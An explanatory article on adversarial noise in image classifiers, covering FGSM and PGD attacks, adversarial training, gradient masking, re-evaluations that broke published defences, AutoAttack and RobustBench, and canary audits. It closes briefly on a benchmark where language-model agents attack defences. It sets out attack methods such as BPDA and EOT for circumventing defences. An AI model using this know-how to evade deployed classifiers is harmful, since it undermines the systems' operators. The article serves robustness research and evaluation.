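# Modelling adversarial noise to defend machine-learning classifiers

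## What is adversarial noise, and what would it mean to model it?

Adversarial noise is a small change that an attacker makes to the input of a machine-learning classifier so that the classifier gives a wrong label. In a photograph, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. An input with this noise is called an adversarial example. Researchers have studied adversarial noise in image classifiers, malware detectors, ad blockers and voice assistants, though most measurements come from image classification. The usual defence, adversarial training, generates attacked inputs during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. Other defences model the noise, which, depending on the paper, can mean learning how it flips labels, describing the changes attackers make, treating it as one of the causes of the image, removing it, or proving a limit on what it can do.

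Two groups reported the problem in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. They treated evasion as an optimisation problem, minimising the detector's score for a malicious file while keeping the altered file within a fixed distance of the original. They evaded the detectors easily by following the gradient of the score. Christian Szegedy and co-workers found the same weakness in deep networks that recognise images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) recounts their findings that on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, people could not tell some altered images from the originals, and one altered image often fooled several networks with different designs or different training data.

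### The classifier and its gradient

A classifier is a function with many adjustable weights, written together as $\theta$. Given an input $x$, it computes a score for each class, converts the scores into probabilities and returns the most probable class. CIFAR-10, the dataset most often used to test defences, consists of colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so $x$ is a list of 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually rescale these from 0–255 to 0–1.

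Training aims to reduce the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a measure of the classifier's error, where $y$ is the true label. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to $y$. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is the direction in which small changes to the weights raise the loss fastest, so training moves the weights in the opposite direction. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$. This gradient shows whether slightly increasing or decreasing each of the 3,072 numbers would raise the loss, and how strongly. Backpropagation computes both gradients, so one step of an attack takes about as much computation as one step of training.

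### Norms, budgets and threat models

Write the noise as $\delta$, so that the adversarial example is $x+\delta$. A norm measures its size, and two norms dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}.$$

The $\ell_\infty$ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single number, and the $\ell_2$ norm is its Euclidean length. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest norm the attacker may use. On CIFAR-10 the standard budgets are 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$, which lets every colour value move by up to 8 of its 255 steps, and 0.5 in $\ell_2$. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget. Changing one colour value by 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale fits the $\ell_2$ budget but is about 16 times the $\ell_\infty$ budget. A claim of robustness therefore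 means little without a stated norm and budget.

The budget is one part of a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, can do and knows. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that a defence without a threat model is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Some attackers accept any wrong label, others want a particular one, and a malware author only wants a malicious file classified as harmless. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets match real attackers poorly, since someone vandalising a road sign does not measure the change to each pixel. They still use norm budgets because these make robustness a well-defined quantity, and because a classifier that fails inside a small norm ball will almost certainly also fail against an attacker with fewer restrictions.

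Defences most often fail over what the attacker is assumed to know. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that says to assume the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and hard to extract, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input. A single fixed random vector added to every output does not qualify, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), even defenders who keep their weights secret should assume, at a minimum, that the attacker knows the architecture and the training algorithm and can send queries.

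An oblivious attacker computes the attack against the undefended classifier, while an adaptive attacker uses full knowledge of the defence. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to oblivious attacks an "absolute bare-minimum" that does not indicate how a defence will fare later. One reason is gradient masking, in which a defence disrupts the gradients that standard attacks follow without eliminating the adversarial examples. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on systems that learn to predict their environment, applies the same standard to its evidence, classing any test of a fixed perturbation against a fixed defence as non-adaptive.

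### Why chosen noise differs from random noise

The word "noise" suggests static, and classifiers tolerate a good deal of static. A linear classifier is enough to show why chosen noise is so much worse; the argument is from Goodfellow and colleagues. Suppose there are two classes, and the classifier computes a score $g(x)=w^\top x+b$ and answers "positive" when the score is above zero. Adding $\delta$ changes the score by $w^\top\delta$. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget the attacker's best move is to shift every input number by the full $\varepsilon$, each in the direction that its weight makes harmful. If $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ the average absolute size of a weight, the score moves by

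$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=\varepsilon m n.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image with an average weight size of 0.01, that is $(8/255)\times0.01\times3072\approx0.96$.

If a coin toss instead decides the direction of each shift, and its size stays at 8/255, the noise is exactly as large in either norm, but its contributions mostly cancel. The average change in the score is zero, and the typical change, its standard deviation, is $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. If all the weights have size 0.01, this is $\varepsilon m\sqrt{n}\approx0.017$. Chosen noise therefore changes the score more by a factor of $\sqrt{3072}$, about 55. (If the weights vary in size, the factor is somewhat smaller, about 44 for weights that follow a bell curve.) The factor grows with the size of the image, to about 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

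If an image has a score of 0.5, the attacker moves the score to −0.46 and the label flips. Random signs typically leave the score between 0.48 and 0.52. To flip the label, they would have to shift it by almost 29 standard deviations, which has a probability below one in $10^{179}$. No feasible amount of random testing would find the failure. Even much more frequent failures are hard to find this way. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault.

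Measurements agree with the arithmetic. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. Worst-case noise with a budget of 0.25, large but still legible on nearly black-and-white digits, raised the error to 99%. For deep networks they proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which treats the loss as if it were linear around $x$ and takes one full-sized step:

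$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

On the full ten-digit task, 89.4% of the resulting images fooled a network with no defence. Training the network on images with random $\pm\varepsilon$ noise only reduced this to 86.2%, while training it on FGSM noise reduced it to 17.9%.

Goodfellow and colleagues' conclusion that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed exactly where the linear pieces of trained networks begin and end. It found that an image and its FGSM version lie on different pieces, with markedly more bends along the FGSM direction than along a random one. The linear calculation proves that high dimension is sufficient for adversarial noise to exist, but it poorly describes what happens inside a deep network between $x$ and $x+\delta$.

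### Projected gradient descent

If the loss is curved, one long step can overshoot, and several short ones do better. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses this idea. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard attack. Its $\ell_\infty$ form is as follows.

1. Pick a random starting point within the budget around the original image $x$.
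2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current image.
3. Move every number by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign, so that the loss rises.
4. Project back: clip any number that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, and keep every number within the valid range for a pixel.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times and submit the final image.

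Steps 2 to 4 amount to

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big),$$

where $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the clipping. (The name says descent although the loss goes up, because the procedure descends on the negative loss.) On CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues used $\varepsilon=8$ on the 0–255 scale and seven steps of size 2 during training, which can carry a colour value 14 units through an allowed range of 16. Biggio and colleagues had already used the same loop of stepping and projecting against their PDF detectors.

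PGD may not find the worst noise, because the loss has many separate peaks within the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times on individual images and found that the peaks were far apart but had very similar heights. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack. Because that attack may miss the worst noise, the figure is an upper estimate of the true value, and a better attack can only lower the estimate.

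### Adversarial training and what it leaves open

Mądry and colleagues wrote the defence and the attack as one problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Here $S$ is the set of permitted perturbations, for example all $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_\infty\le8/255$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack, which PGD approximates, and the outer minimum is training. For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the resulting images. Danskin's theorem says that for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst-case point is the right one for the outer problem. Real networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so the theorem does not strictly apply, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

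With ordinary training, their wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images classified correctly. With adversarial training, it reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. Later defences have greatly improved on the 45.8%. Adversarial training still has three weaknesses, which Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) cite as reasons to seek alternatives in *TARO*, a paper on removing noise from images: its robustness depends on the kind of perturbation used in training, it requires a lot of computation, and it lowers clean accuracy.

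Early experiments showed that the robustness gained from adversarial training depends on the attack used in training. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step FGSM at the larger budgets, the network learned to handle FGSM images but had no resistance to PGD. Training on PGD protects against more attacks, but not all. In *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy was 42.4% under 40-step PGD and 39.0% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. An attack that exploits spatial structure in the image reduced its accuracy to 15.4%. Two attacks that search for the smallest harmful $\ell_2$ change reduced it to about zero, but these results are weaker evidence than they seem, because such attacks do not keep to the training budget and almost any network fails if the change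 is large enough. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, also used other norms to attack ten CIFAR-10 models from an $\ell_\infty$ robustness leaderboard, and reports worst-case failures that a single-norm test misses.

Seven steps of PGD add seven forward and backward passes to every weight update. Single-step training takes far less computation but risks catastrophic overfitting. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), a comparison of methods that reduce this computation, describes how a network can abruptly lose nearly all its robustness in the middle of training while its clean accuracy stays high. One remedy, from *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), adds a guard to a single-step method that otherwise collapsed in half of its runs. The guarded method reaches 50.45% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the only better result in the paper's comparison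 comes from a multi-step method that takes several times the computation. More efficient training does not settle how far the approach can go, however. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) extrapolated from 238 training runs that the methods of the time would need thousands of years on a leading supercomputer to match human robustness. An extrapolation that long is unreliable in its details, but it would have to be wrong by a huge factor for simply adding more computation to look sensible.

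Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured how much clean accuracy robust models lose across the field. The 98 CIFAR-10 models in his comparison at 8/255 average 87.5% on clean images, 7.6 points below ordinarily trained networks of the same or a closely related architecture and 12 points below the best ordinary model. The gap to matched architectures widens to 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, a harder task with a hundred classes. Even the most robust CIFAR-10 model, with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, is 5.9 points below the best ordinary model on clean images.

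### What "modelling the noise" can mean

Adversarial training uses each of millions of perturbations for one update, then discards it, keeping the updated weights but no description of the noise. Zhou and colleagues object that the method does not explicitly model the noise, so it cannot use the relation between an attacked image and the original to recover the correct label.

Their own proposal is to model what the noise does to labels. For an input $x'$ that may or may not carry noise, they learn a label transition matrix with entries

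$$T_{ij}(x')=P(\text{true label is }j\mid\text{given label is }i,\ \text{input is }x').$$

Each clean training image is given its true label, and each attacked one is given the wrong label that the attack produced. Multiplying the classifier's probabilities by the matrix gives corrected probabilities. The matrix is attractive because it is much smaller than the image. On CIFAR-10 it has 100 entries, while an image has 3,072 numbers. Zhou and colleagues argue that defences that reconstruct the pixels tend to damage the picture visibly or leave some noise behind.

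A defender can instead model the perturbations themselves. The set $S$ in adversarial training is already a crude model of the attacker, since it allows every change up to 8/255 and nothing larger. A defender could learn a better set from examples of real changes, or learn a probability distribution $p(\delta\mid x)$ over the noise an attacker is likely to add to a given image, and then train against samples from it.

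Generative classifiers approach the matter from the other end. Such a classifier models how images come about, and picks the class that best explains the one in front of it. The noise can enter this story as a hidden cause $m$, alongside other hidden factors $z$ such as pose or lighting:

$$p(x'\mid y)=\iint p(x'\mid y,z,m)\,p(z)\,p(m)\,dz\,dm.$$

If $m$ can account for the odd pattern in the pixels, the class $y$ does not have to.

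Purification means estimating the clean image and classifying that estimate. Wesego and Rooshenas state it as inference: given the attacked image $x'$, find the $x$ that maximises $\log p(x'\mid x)+\log p(x)$. The term $p(x)$ measures how plausible $x$ is as a natural image. The term $p(x'\mid x)$ models the noise by giving the probability that an attacker who started from $x$ would end at $x'$. This noise model can be a simple bell curve around $x$, which ignores what attackers actually do, or a network can learn it from examples of attacks. Wesego and Rooshenas note that a learned model depends on the attacks used to train it, which is one of the faults that purification was meant to avoid.

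The last meaning is to prove a bound on the noise's worst effect without describing what the noise looks like. This is easy for the linear classifier, because no $\ell_\infty$ noise of size $\varepsilon$ can move the score by more than $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, which is $30.72\,\varepsilon$ in the example above. An image with a score of 0.5 therefore keeps its label against every attack up to $\varepsilon=0.0163$, or four steps out of 255, but at five steps an attacker can change the label. For deep networks the calculation is hard, and the bounds that people can compute are often much larger than the true worst effect.

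All of these approaches face a difficulty that ordinary noise does not present. Static in a microphone has some distribution, and the distribution stays put while engineers build a filter for it. An attacker chooses $\delta$ after seeing the finished system. If $F_{\theta,\phi}$ is the whole defended classifier, with weights $\theta$ and a noise model with parameters $\phi$, the noise it will meet is

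$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\delta\in S}L(F_{\theta,\phi},x+\delta,y),$$

which depends on $\phi$. Improving the noise model changes the noise. Zhou and colleagues respond by training the classifier and the transition matrix together against freshly generated attacks. A proof avoids the problem inside its budget, because it covers every $\delta$ there, including the ones an attacker would pick after reading it.

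To make the linear classifier reject positive images, an attacker subtracts the same pattern, $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, from every one of them. A defender could learn the pattern from a few examples and add it back to each incoming image. This raises every score by 0.96, so attacked positive images are classified correctly again. But it also mislabels unattacked negative images that originally scored between −0.96 and 0. An attacker who knows about the correction can then add the pattern to negative images, flipping any that originally scored above −1.93.

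## How are defences tested, and why have so many failed?

The linear defence that adds the attacker's pattern back to every image would pass an oblivious test and fail an adaptive one. Similarly, inventors of published defences have repeatedly reported that most attacks fail, and other researchers have then found attacks that succeed. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences broken this way in a draft of *AutoAdvExBench*.

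### Why a failed attack proves little

Let $f$ be the defended classifier, $S$ the set of permitted perturbations and $N$ the number of test images. The robust accuracy that a defender would like to know is

$$R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{\delta\in S}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big],$$

where the bracket is worth 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. An image counts only if every permitted perturbation leaves its label correct. No tester can try them all. With $k$ attacks, where attack $j$ turns $x_i$ into $a_j(x_i)$, the tester measures

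$$\hat R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{1\le j\le k}\ \mathbf{1}\big[f(a_j(x_i))=y_i\big]\ \ge\ R.$$

Nothing in $\hat R$ itself shows how far above $R$ it lies.

The minimum belongs inside the sum because different attacks defeat different images. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested one network with four attacks, which separately left accuracies of 59.1%, 33.6%, 31.2% and 64.2%. If an image counts as a failure when any of the four attacks defeats it, accuracy drops to 29.4%. Reporting only the lowest separate accuracy would have overstated this network's robustness by almost two percentage points.

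Computing $R$ exactly is rarely possible. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Proofs can give a lower bound on $R$, but it is often far below the true value. One successful attack can refute a claim of robustness, but an attack may fail either because no harmful perturbation exists or because the search missed it.

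### Gradient masking

Gradient masking is a common reason why tests miss a perturbation. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner describe three forms of it, which designers of defences often introduce unintentionally.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that on a ten-step scale 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.67 changes nothing, while raising it past 0.7 turns a zero into a one. Because the encoding changes only in steps, its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attack that follows the gradient therefore makes no progress, even though raising the value by 0.05 would change the classifier's input.

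Stochastic gradients come from defences that draw new random numbers for each input. One rescales the image to a random size and pads the edges at random. Another, stochastic activation pruning, switches off a random selection of the network's units. A change to the input computed from the gradient for one draw may not fool the network on the next.

Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a network many times, feeding each output back in. Backpropagation then multiplies together one factor per pass. If each factor is 0.5, a hundred passes shrink the gradient by a factor of about $10^{30}$; if each is 1.5, they enlarge it by more than $10^{17}$. PixelDefend, which repairs an image pixel by pixel before classification, has this structure.

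Rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic can also mask a gradient. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined a defence that replaces the usual training loss. The top class typically scored near 0 and all the others near −200, which gives the wrong classes probabilities of about $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$. The 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks cannot hold a positive number below about $10^{-45}$, so these probabilities are rounded to zero and the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes exactly zero. Croce and Hein used an improved form of PGD to attack a network trained this way. The attack reduced accuracy from 93.5% on clean images to only 89.5% when it used cross-entropy, but to zero when it used a loss that ignores the overall scale of the scores.

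Evaluators have general answers to all of this. If a defence contains a step that gradients cannot pass through, they run the real step when computing the classifier's output but substitute a smooth, similar function when working backwards. Many defences begin with a filter $g$ that returns almost the image it received. Since $g(x)\approx x$, the substitute can be the function that changes nothing:

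$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\ \approx\ \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}.$$

Athalye and colleagues called this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps, but it still finds an adversarial example.

Averaging deals with randomness. Expectation over transformation (EOT) replaces the gradient for a single random draw $t$ with the mean over many draws:

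$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla_x f(t_k(x)).$$

The random error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a hundred draws reduce it tenfold. Ten draws per step were enough against stochastic activation pruning. For defences with long loops, evaluators either use BPDA to bypass the loop or rewrite the search to cover only images that the loop would leave unchanged.

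### The re-evaluations of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed, without proof, to be robust against attackers with full knowledge. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh partly.

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), thermometer encoding's accuracy under attack fell from a reported 50% to 0%, and PixelDefend's from 46% to 9%. Stochastic activation pruning, which had originally been tested only with one-step attacks, also fell to 0%, and a detector based on the distances between neighbouring inputs fell to 5%. On ImageNet, random resizing fell from 32.8% to 0%. A set of image transformations, including one that rebuilds the picture from patches of clean photographs, fell from a reported accuracy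 of over 60% to 0%.

The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces a handwritten digit with a similar one from an image generator. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect version of the defence would have left unchanged. The real version searches imprecisely for a similar digit, and its errors happened to spoil some of the attacks, so it kept 55% accuracy.

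Both defences without masked gradients used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' network was still 47% accurate under attack. The other was 15% accurate when perturbations were limited to half the size, about what its inventors had claimed.

Researchers responded by testing more carefully. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then chose a varied set of thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and reported on all of them. All thirteen proved weaker than claimed. The table lists the defences with comparable accuracies, all on CIFAR-10 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The budget is about 8/255 unless stated.

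| Defence | Reported accuracy | Accuracy on re-test |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All (only the largest values in a layer survive), with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Replacement for the cross-entropy training loss | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes across many networks | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble trained for diversity (budget 0.01) | 48.4% | 0% |
| EMPIR, an ensemble with mixed numerical precision | 13.5% (budget 0.1) | 1.5% |
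| Mixup inference (blends the input with other images) | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net (deletes pixels and reconstructs them) | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Adversarially trained detectors added to a classifier | 30% | 11% |
| Adversarially trained detectors used as the classifier | 55% | 37% |

The attack on mixup inference removed nearly all of what the defence added but left the underlying network's own robustness in place. That adversarially trained network scored 42.5% without mixup inference, so the case is less dramatic than it looks.

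The other defences do not fit the table. A detector that had caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 caught none of the new ones. A generative classifier failed on every attacked CIFAR-10 image. A compression scheme for handwritten digits was claimed to be over 75% accurate after changes to 55 pixels, but changing about 15 was typically enough to fool it, the same as with no defence. An attacker needed a median distortion of 46 units on a scale of 65,536 to fool a detector for speech recognition, compared with 41 without the detector. The last defence, another detector, contained a copy of the attack used to test it, and a missing operation had weakened both the attack and the copy.

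Tramèr and colleagues used only existing techniques. The defences' inventors had usually tested them with an adaptive attack that had defeated an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Some had also stopped their attacks too early. The diverse ensemble's reported accuracy of 48% came from attacks of ten small steps. Accuracy fell to 26% with steps three times larger, and to 10% with 250 of those larger steps. Other tests maximised the wrong quantity. One attack on the adversarially trained detectors maximised the highest score among the wrong classes, which it could do by raising every class's score equally, without changing the label.

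Weak attacks also do harm when a defender trains on them. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, which fell to 30% under BPDA, while adversarial training without the encoding gives about 50%. k-Winners and ME-Net, each combined with adversarial training, also ended up less accurate under attack than adversarial training alone. Masked gradients had weakened the attacks used in training, so the networks learned to resist noise that a competent attacker would not use. Any defence that learns a model of the noise from examples can fail in the same way.

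Tramèr and colleagues do not conclude that the ideas are worthless. ME-Net's underlying classifier, which was trained without attacks, kept about 10% accuracy under attack when its preprocessing was removed, while an ordinary network's accuracy usually falls to zero. But a small real gain like this can go unnoticed when the reported gain is much larger and mostly false.

### Warning signs in a published evaluation

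A reader can often spot a doubtful result without running any code. These signs come from the two re-evaluations.

- A stronger attack does worse than a weaker one. Many small steps should beat a single large step, and an attacker who can see the weights should beat one who cannot. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training scored 80% under direct attack but only 67% on adversarial examples borrowed from another network.
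- Accuracy stays high at enormous budgets. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, so no deterministic classifier can exceed 10% on ten equally common classes. The inventors of the error-correcting defence reported nearly 40% at that budget and took their curve as evidence against gradient masking.
- The adaptive attack hardly improves on the oblivious one. For mixup inference the two left about 57% and 63%.
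- Random search succeeds where gradients fail. A few thousand random perturbations per image pushed the generative classifier for digits below 50%. It also mislabelled 5–10% of unmodified digits on any given run, so an attacker could simply resubmit the same image until it failed.
- The listed attacks are close relatives. The diverse ensemble faced three slight variants of the same iterative method, and a defence that stops one will probably stop all three.
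- The claimed robustness exceeds what people have. Changes to 25 pixels can make a person read a digit differently, so a claim of 75% accuracy at 55 pixels is implausible.

Passing these checks is weak evidence of robustness. The original evaluation of the detector that went from catching 71.4% of attacks to none showed no clear warning sign. Tramèr and colleagues also initially expected the adversarially trained detectors to withstand their attacks.

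### AutoAttack and RobustBench

If inventors tune their attacks badly, one remedy is to leave them nothing to tune. Croce and Hein combined four attacks with fixed settings into AutoAttack, which counts an image as lost if any of the four succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that begin with large steps, halve the step size when progress stalls and resume from the best point so far. One of these uses cross-entropy, and the other a loss built to survive the rounding problem described above. In its basic form that loss is

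$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_i$ is the score of class $i$, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves it unchanged. The third attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published papers. They measured lower accuracy than published for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had restarted their own attack 180 times. Mądry and colleagues' network lost only three points, ending at 44.0%. Croce and Hein also tested nine randomised models, averaging the gradients over 20 draws. Accuracy was lower than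 published for all nine, by more than 10 points for seven. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not a definitive one.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, uses the standard budgets on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$ on ImageNet. A separate column gives the lowest accuracy anyone has found by other means. According to Bunzel, RobustBench was still the most widely used standard benchmark in 2026. When Croce and colleagues launched it, the best entries in the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ rankings were all variants of adversarial training with PGD.

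Its rules exclude three kinds of classifier: those whose gradients are generally zero, those that use randomness, and those that run an optimisation loop for each input. When gradients are zero, only gradient-free attacks are left, and these are weaker. Randomness makes gradient estimates noisy. It also makes robust accuracy harder to define, since the same image may get different labels on different runs. An optimisation loop makes backpropagation very computationally demanding or impractical. Croce and colleagues know of no standard test that works reliably across such defences, so they left them out rather than publish inflated scores.

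These exclusions matter for defences that model noise, because many of them sample at random, search for a clean image, or do both. Purifiers based on diffusion models, which rebuild an image through a long series of random steps, present both difficulties. A high AutoAttack score is much weaker evidence of robustness for a defence of this kind than for an ordinary adversarially trained network.

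AutoAttack can also overrate a defence that complies with the rules. The originally reported accuracy of a network with k-Winners layers was 52.4% under attack, but AutoAttack measured 18.5%. Running Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one lowered the figure to 7.4%. Square Attack, which uses random search, had already lowered accuracy by over 10 points more than the gradient attacks had, which suggested that 18.5% was too high. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks' result.

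ME-Net has been tested with both AutoAttack, a standard attack, and a hand-built attack by Tramèr and colleagues, and neither was stronger in every case. AutoAttack with averaged gradients reduced the adversarially trained version's accuracy to 26.3%, compared with 32% under the hand-built attack. The hand-built attack was stronger against the plain version, reducing accuracy to 15%, compared with 18.2% under AutoAttack. The lower figure is the better estimate of robustness in each case, so a careful tester runs both attacks.

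### From one budget to a whole curve

AutoAttack measures accuracy at a single budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object that two defences can trade places when the budget changes. They use minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that changes each image's label. If $d(x_i)$ is the smallest size found for image $i$, then

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[d(x_i)>\varepsilon\big]$$

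estimates robust accuracy at every budget at once.

They built the mixture from a pool of seven attacks by repeatedly giving more computation to whichever attack improved the result most per query. A query is one forward or backward pass through the network. They fitted the mixture on 17 defences and tested it on 13 others. An attack scores 100% if its curve matches the pool's best on every image. With 12,000 queries per image, the mixture equalled or beat AutoAttack on all 13 test defences in the $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute changes), on 12 in $\ell_2$ and on 10 in $\ell_\infty$.

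The improvement is larger in $\ell_2$ than in $\ell_\infty$. In $\ell_2$, the average score rises from 97.1% for AutoAttack to 99.6% for the mixture, and 4,000 queries are enough to match or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13. In $\ell_\infty$, the norm used by the main leaderboards, AutoAttack averages 99.2% and the mixture 99.6%, so the published scores for ordinary adversarially trained networks are probably close to what known attacks can achieve. However, 100% represents only the best result from one pool of attacks, and an attack outside the pool could do better.

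The choice of budget affects rankings more. When Scionis and colleagues changed the budget from the leaderboard's value, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places in $\ell_2$, and all ten ImageNet defences shifted by at least two in $\ell_\infty$. A claim that one defence is more robust than another should therefore specify the budget or include both defences' curves.

### Planting weak points on purpose

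An average over test images can also hide the images that are easiest to attack. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) borrows a method from privacy research, where auditors plant unusual records, called canaries, in the training data. Jung and Szyller select the 1% or 5% of training images that seem to lie nearest a boundary between classes, and replace each true label with the most plausible wrong one. They then train the defended network as usual and identify the canaries for which it learned the wrong label. They count how many of these the network can be made to classify correctly by a perturbation within the budget.

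One network was trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% canaries, using Mądry and colleagues' method. An attack with a budget of 8/255 restored the true label of 91.1% of the canaries the network had learned, and it restored 61.1% with half that budget. An ordinary targeted attack succeeded on 36.8% of correctly classified images. MART and TRADES, two later variants of adversarial training, had very similar robust accuracies on the test set, but their canary rates were 88.6% and 64.3%.

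The 91.1% and the 36.8% measure different things. The ordinary attack pushes an image away from its true class, which works against what the network has learned. The canary attack pushes a mislabelled image back towards its true class, which is easier because the network has trained on other images of that class. Even with canaries and wrong labels chosen at random, the TRADES network had a recovery rate of 52.3%, compared with an ordinary success rate of 38.8%, so careful selection of images explains only part of the gap. The audit is better evidence of where a network is fragile than of how often it would fail in use.

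Jung and Szyller also audited two defences that come with proofs. For randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image, the average certified $\ell_2$ radius was 0.449 on ordinary images and 0.061 on canaries, the images chosen to be difficult. For CROWN-IBP, which computes bounds through the network layer by layer, the corresponding $\ell_\infty$ averages were 0.0459 and 0.0090. No attack succeeded inside a certified radius, even on canaries, but CROWN-IBP certified no radius for about 4.6% of its canaries.

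### Can machines do the adaptive testing?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis. AutoAdvExBench tests whether language models can do that analysis. An agent receives a defence's paper and code, and must produce images that fool the defended classifier. Anyone can check the result by measuring the classifier's accuracy on those images.

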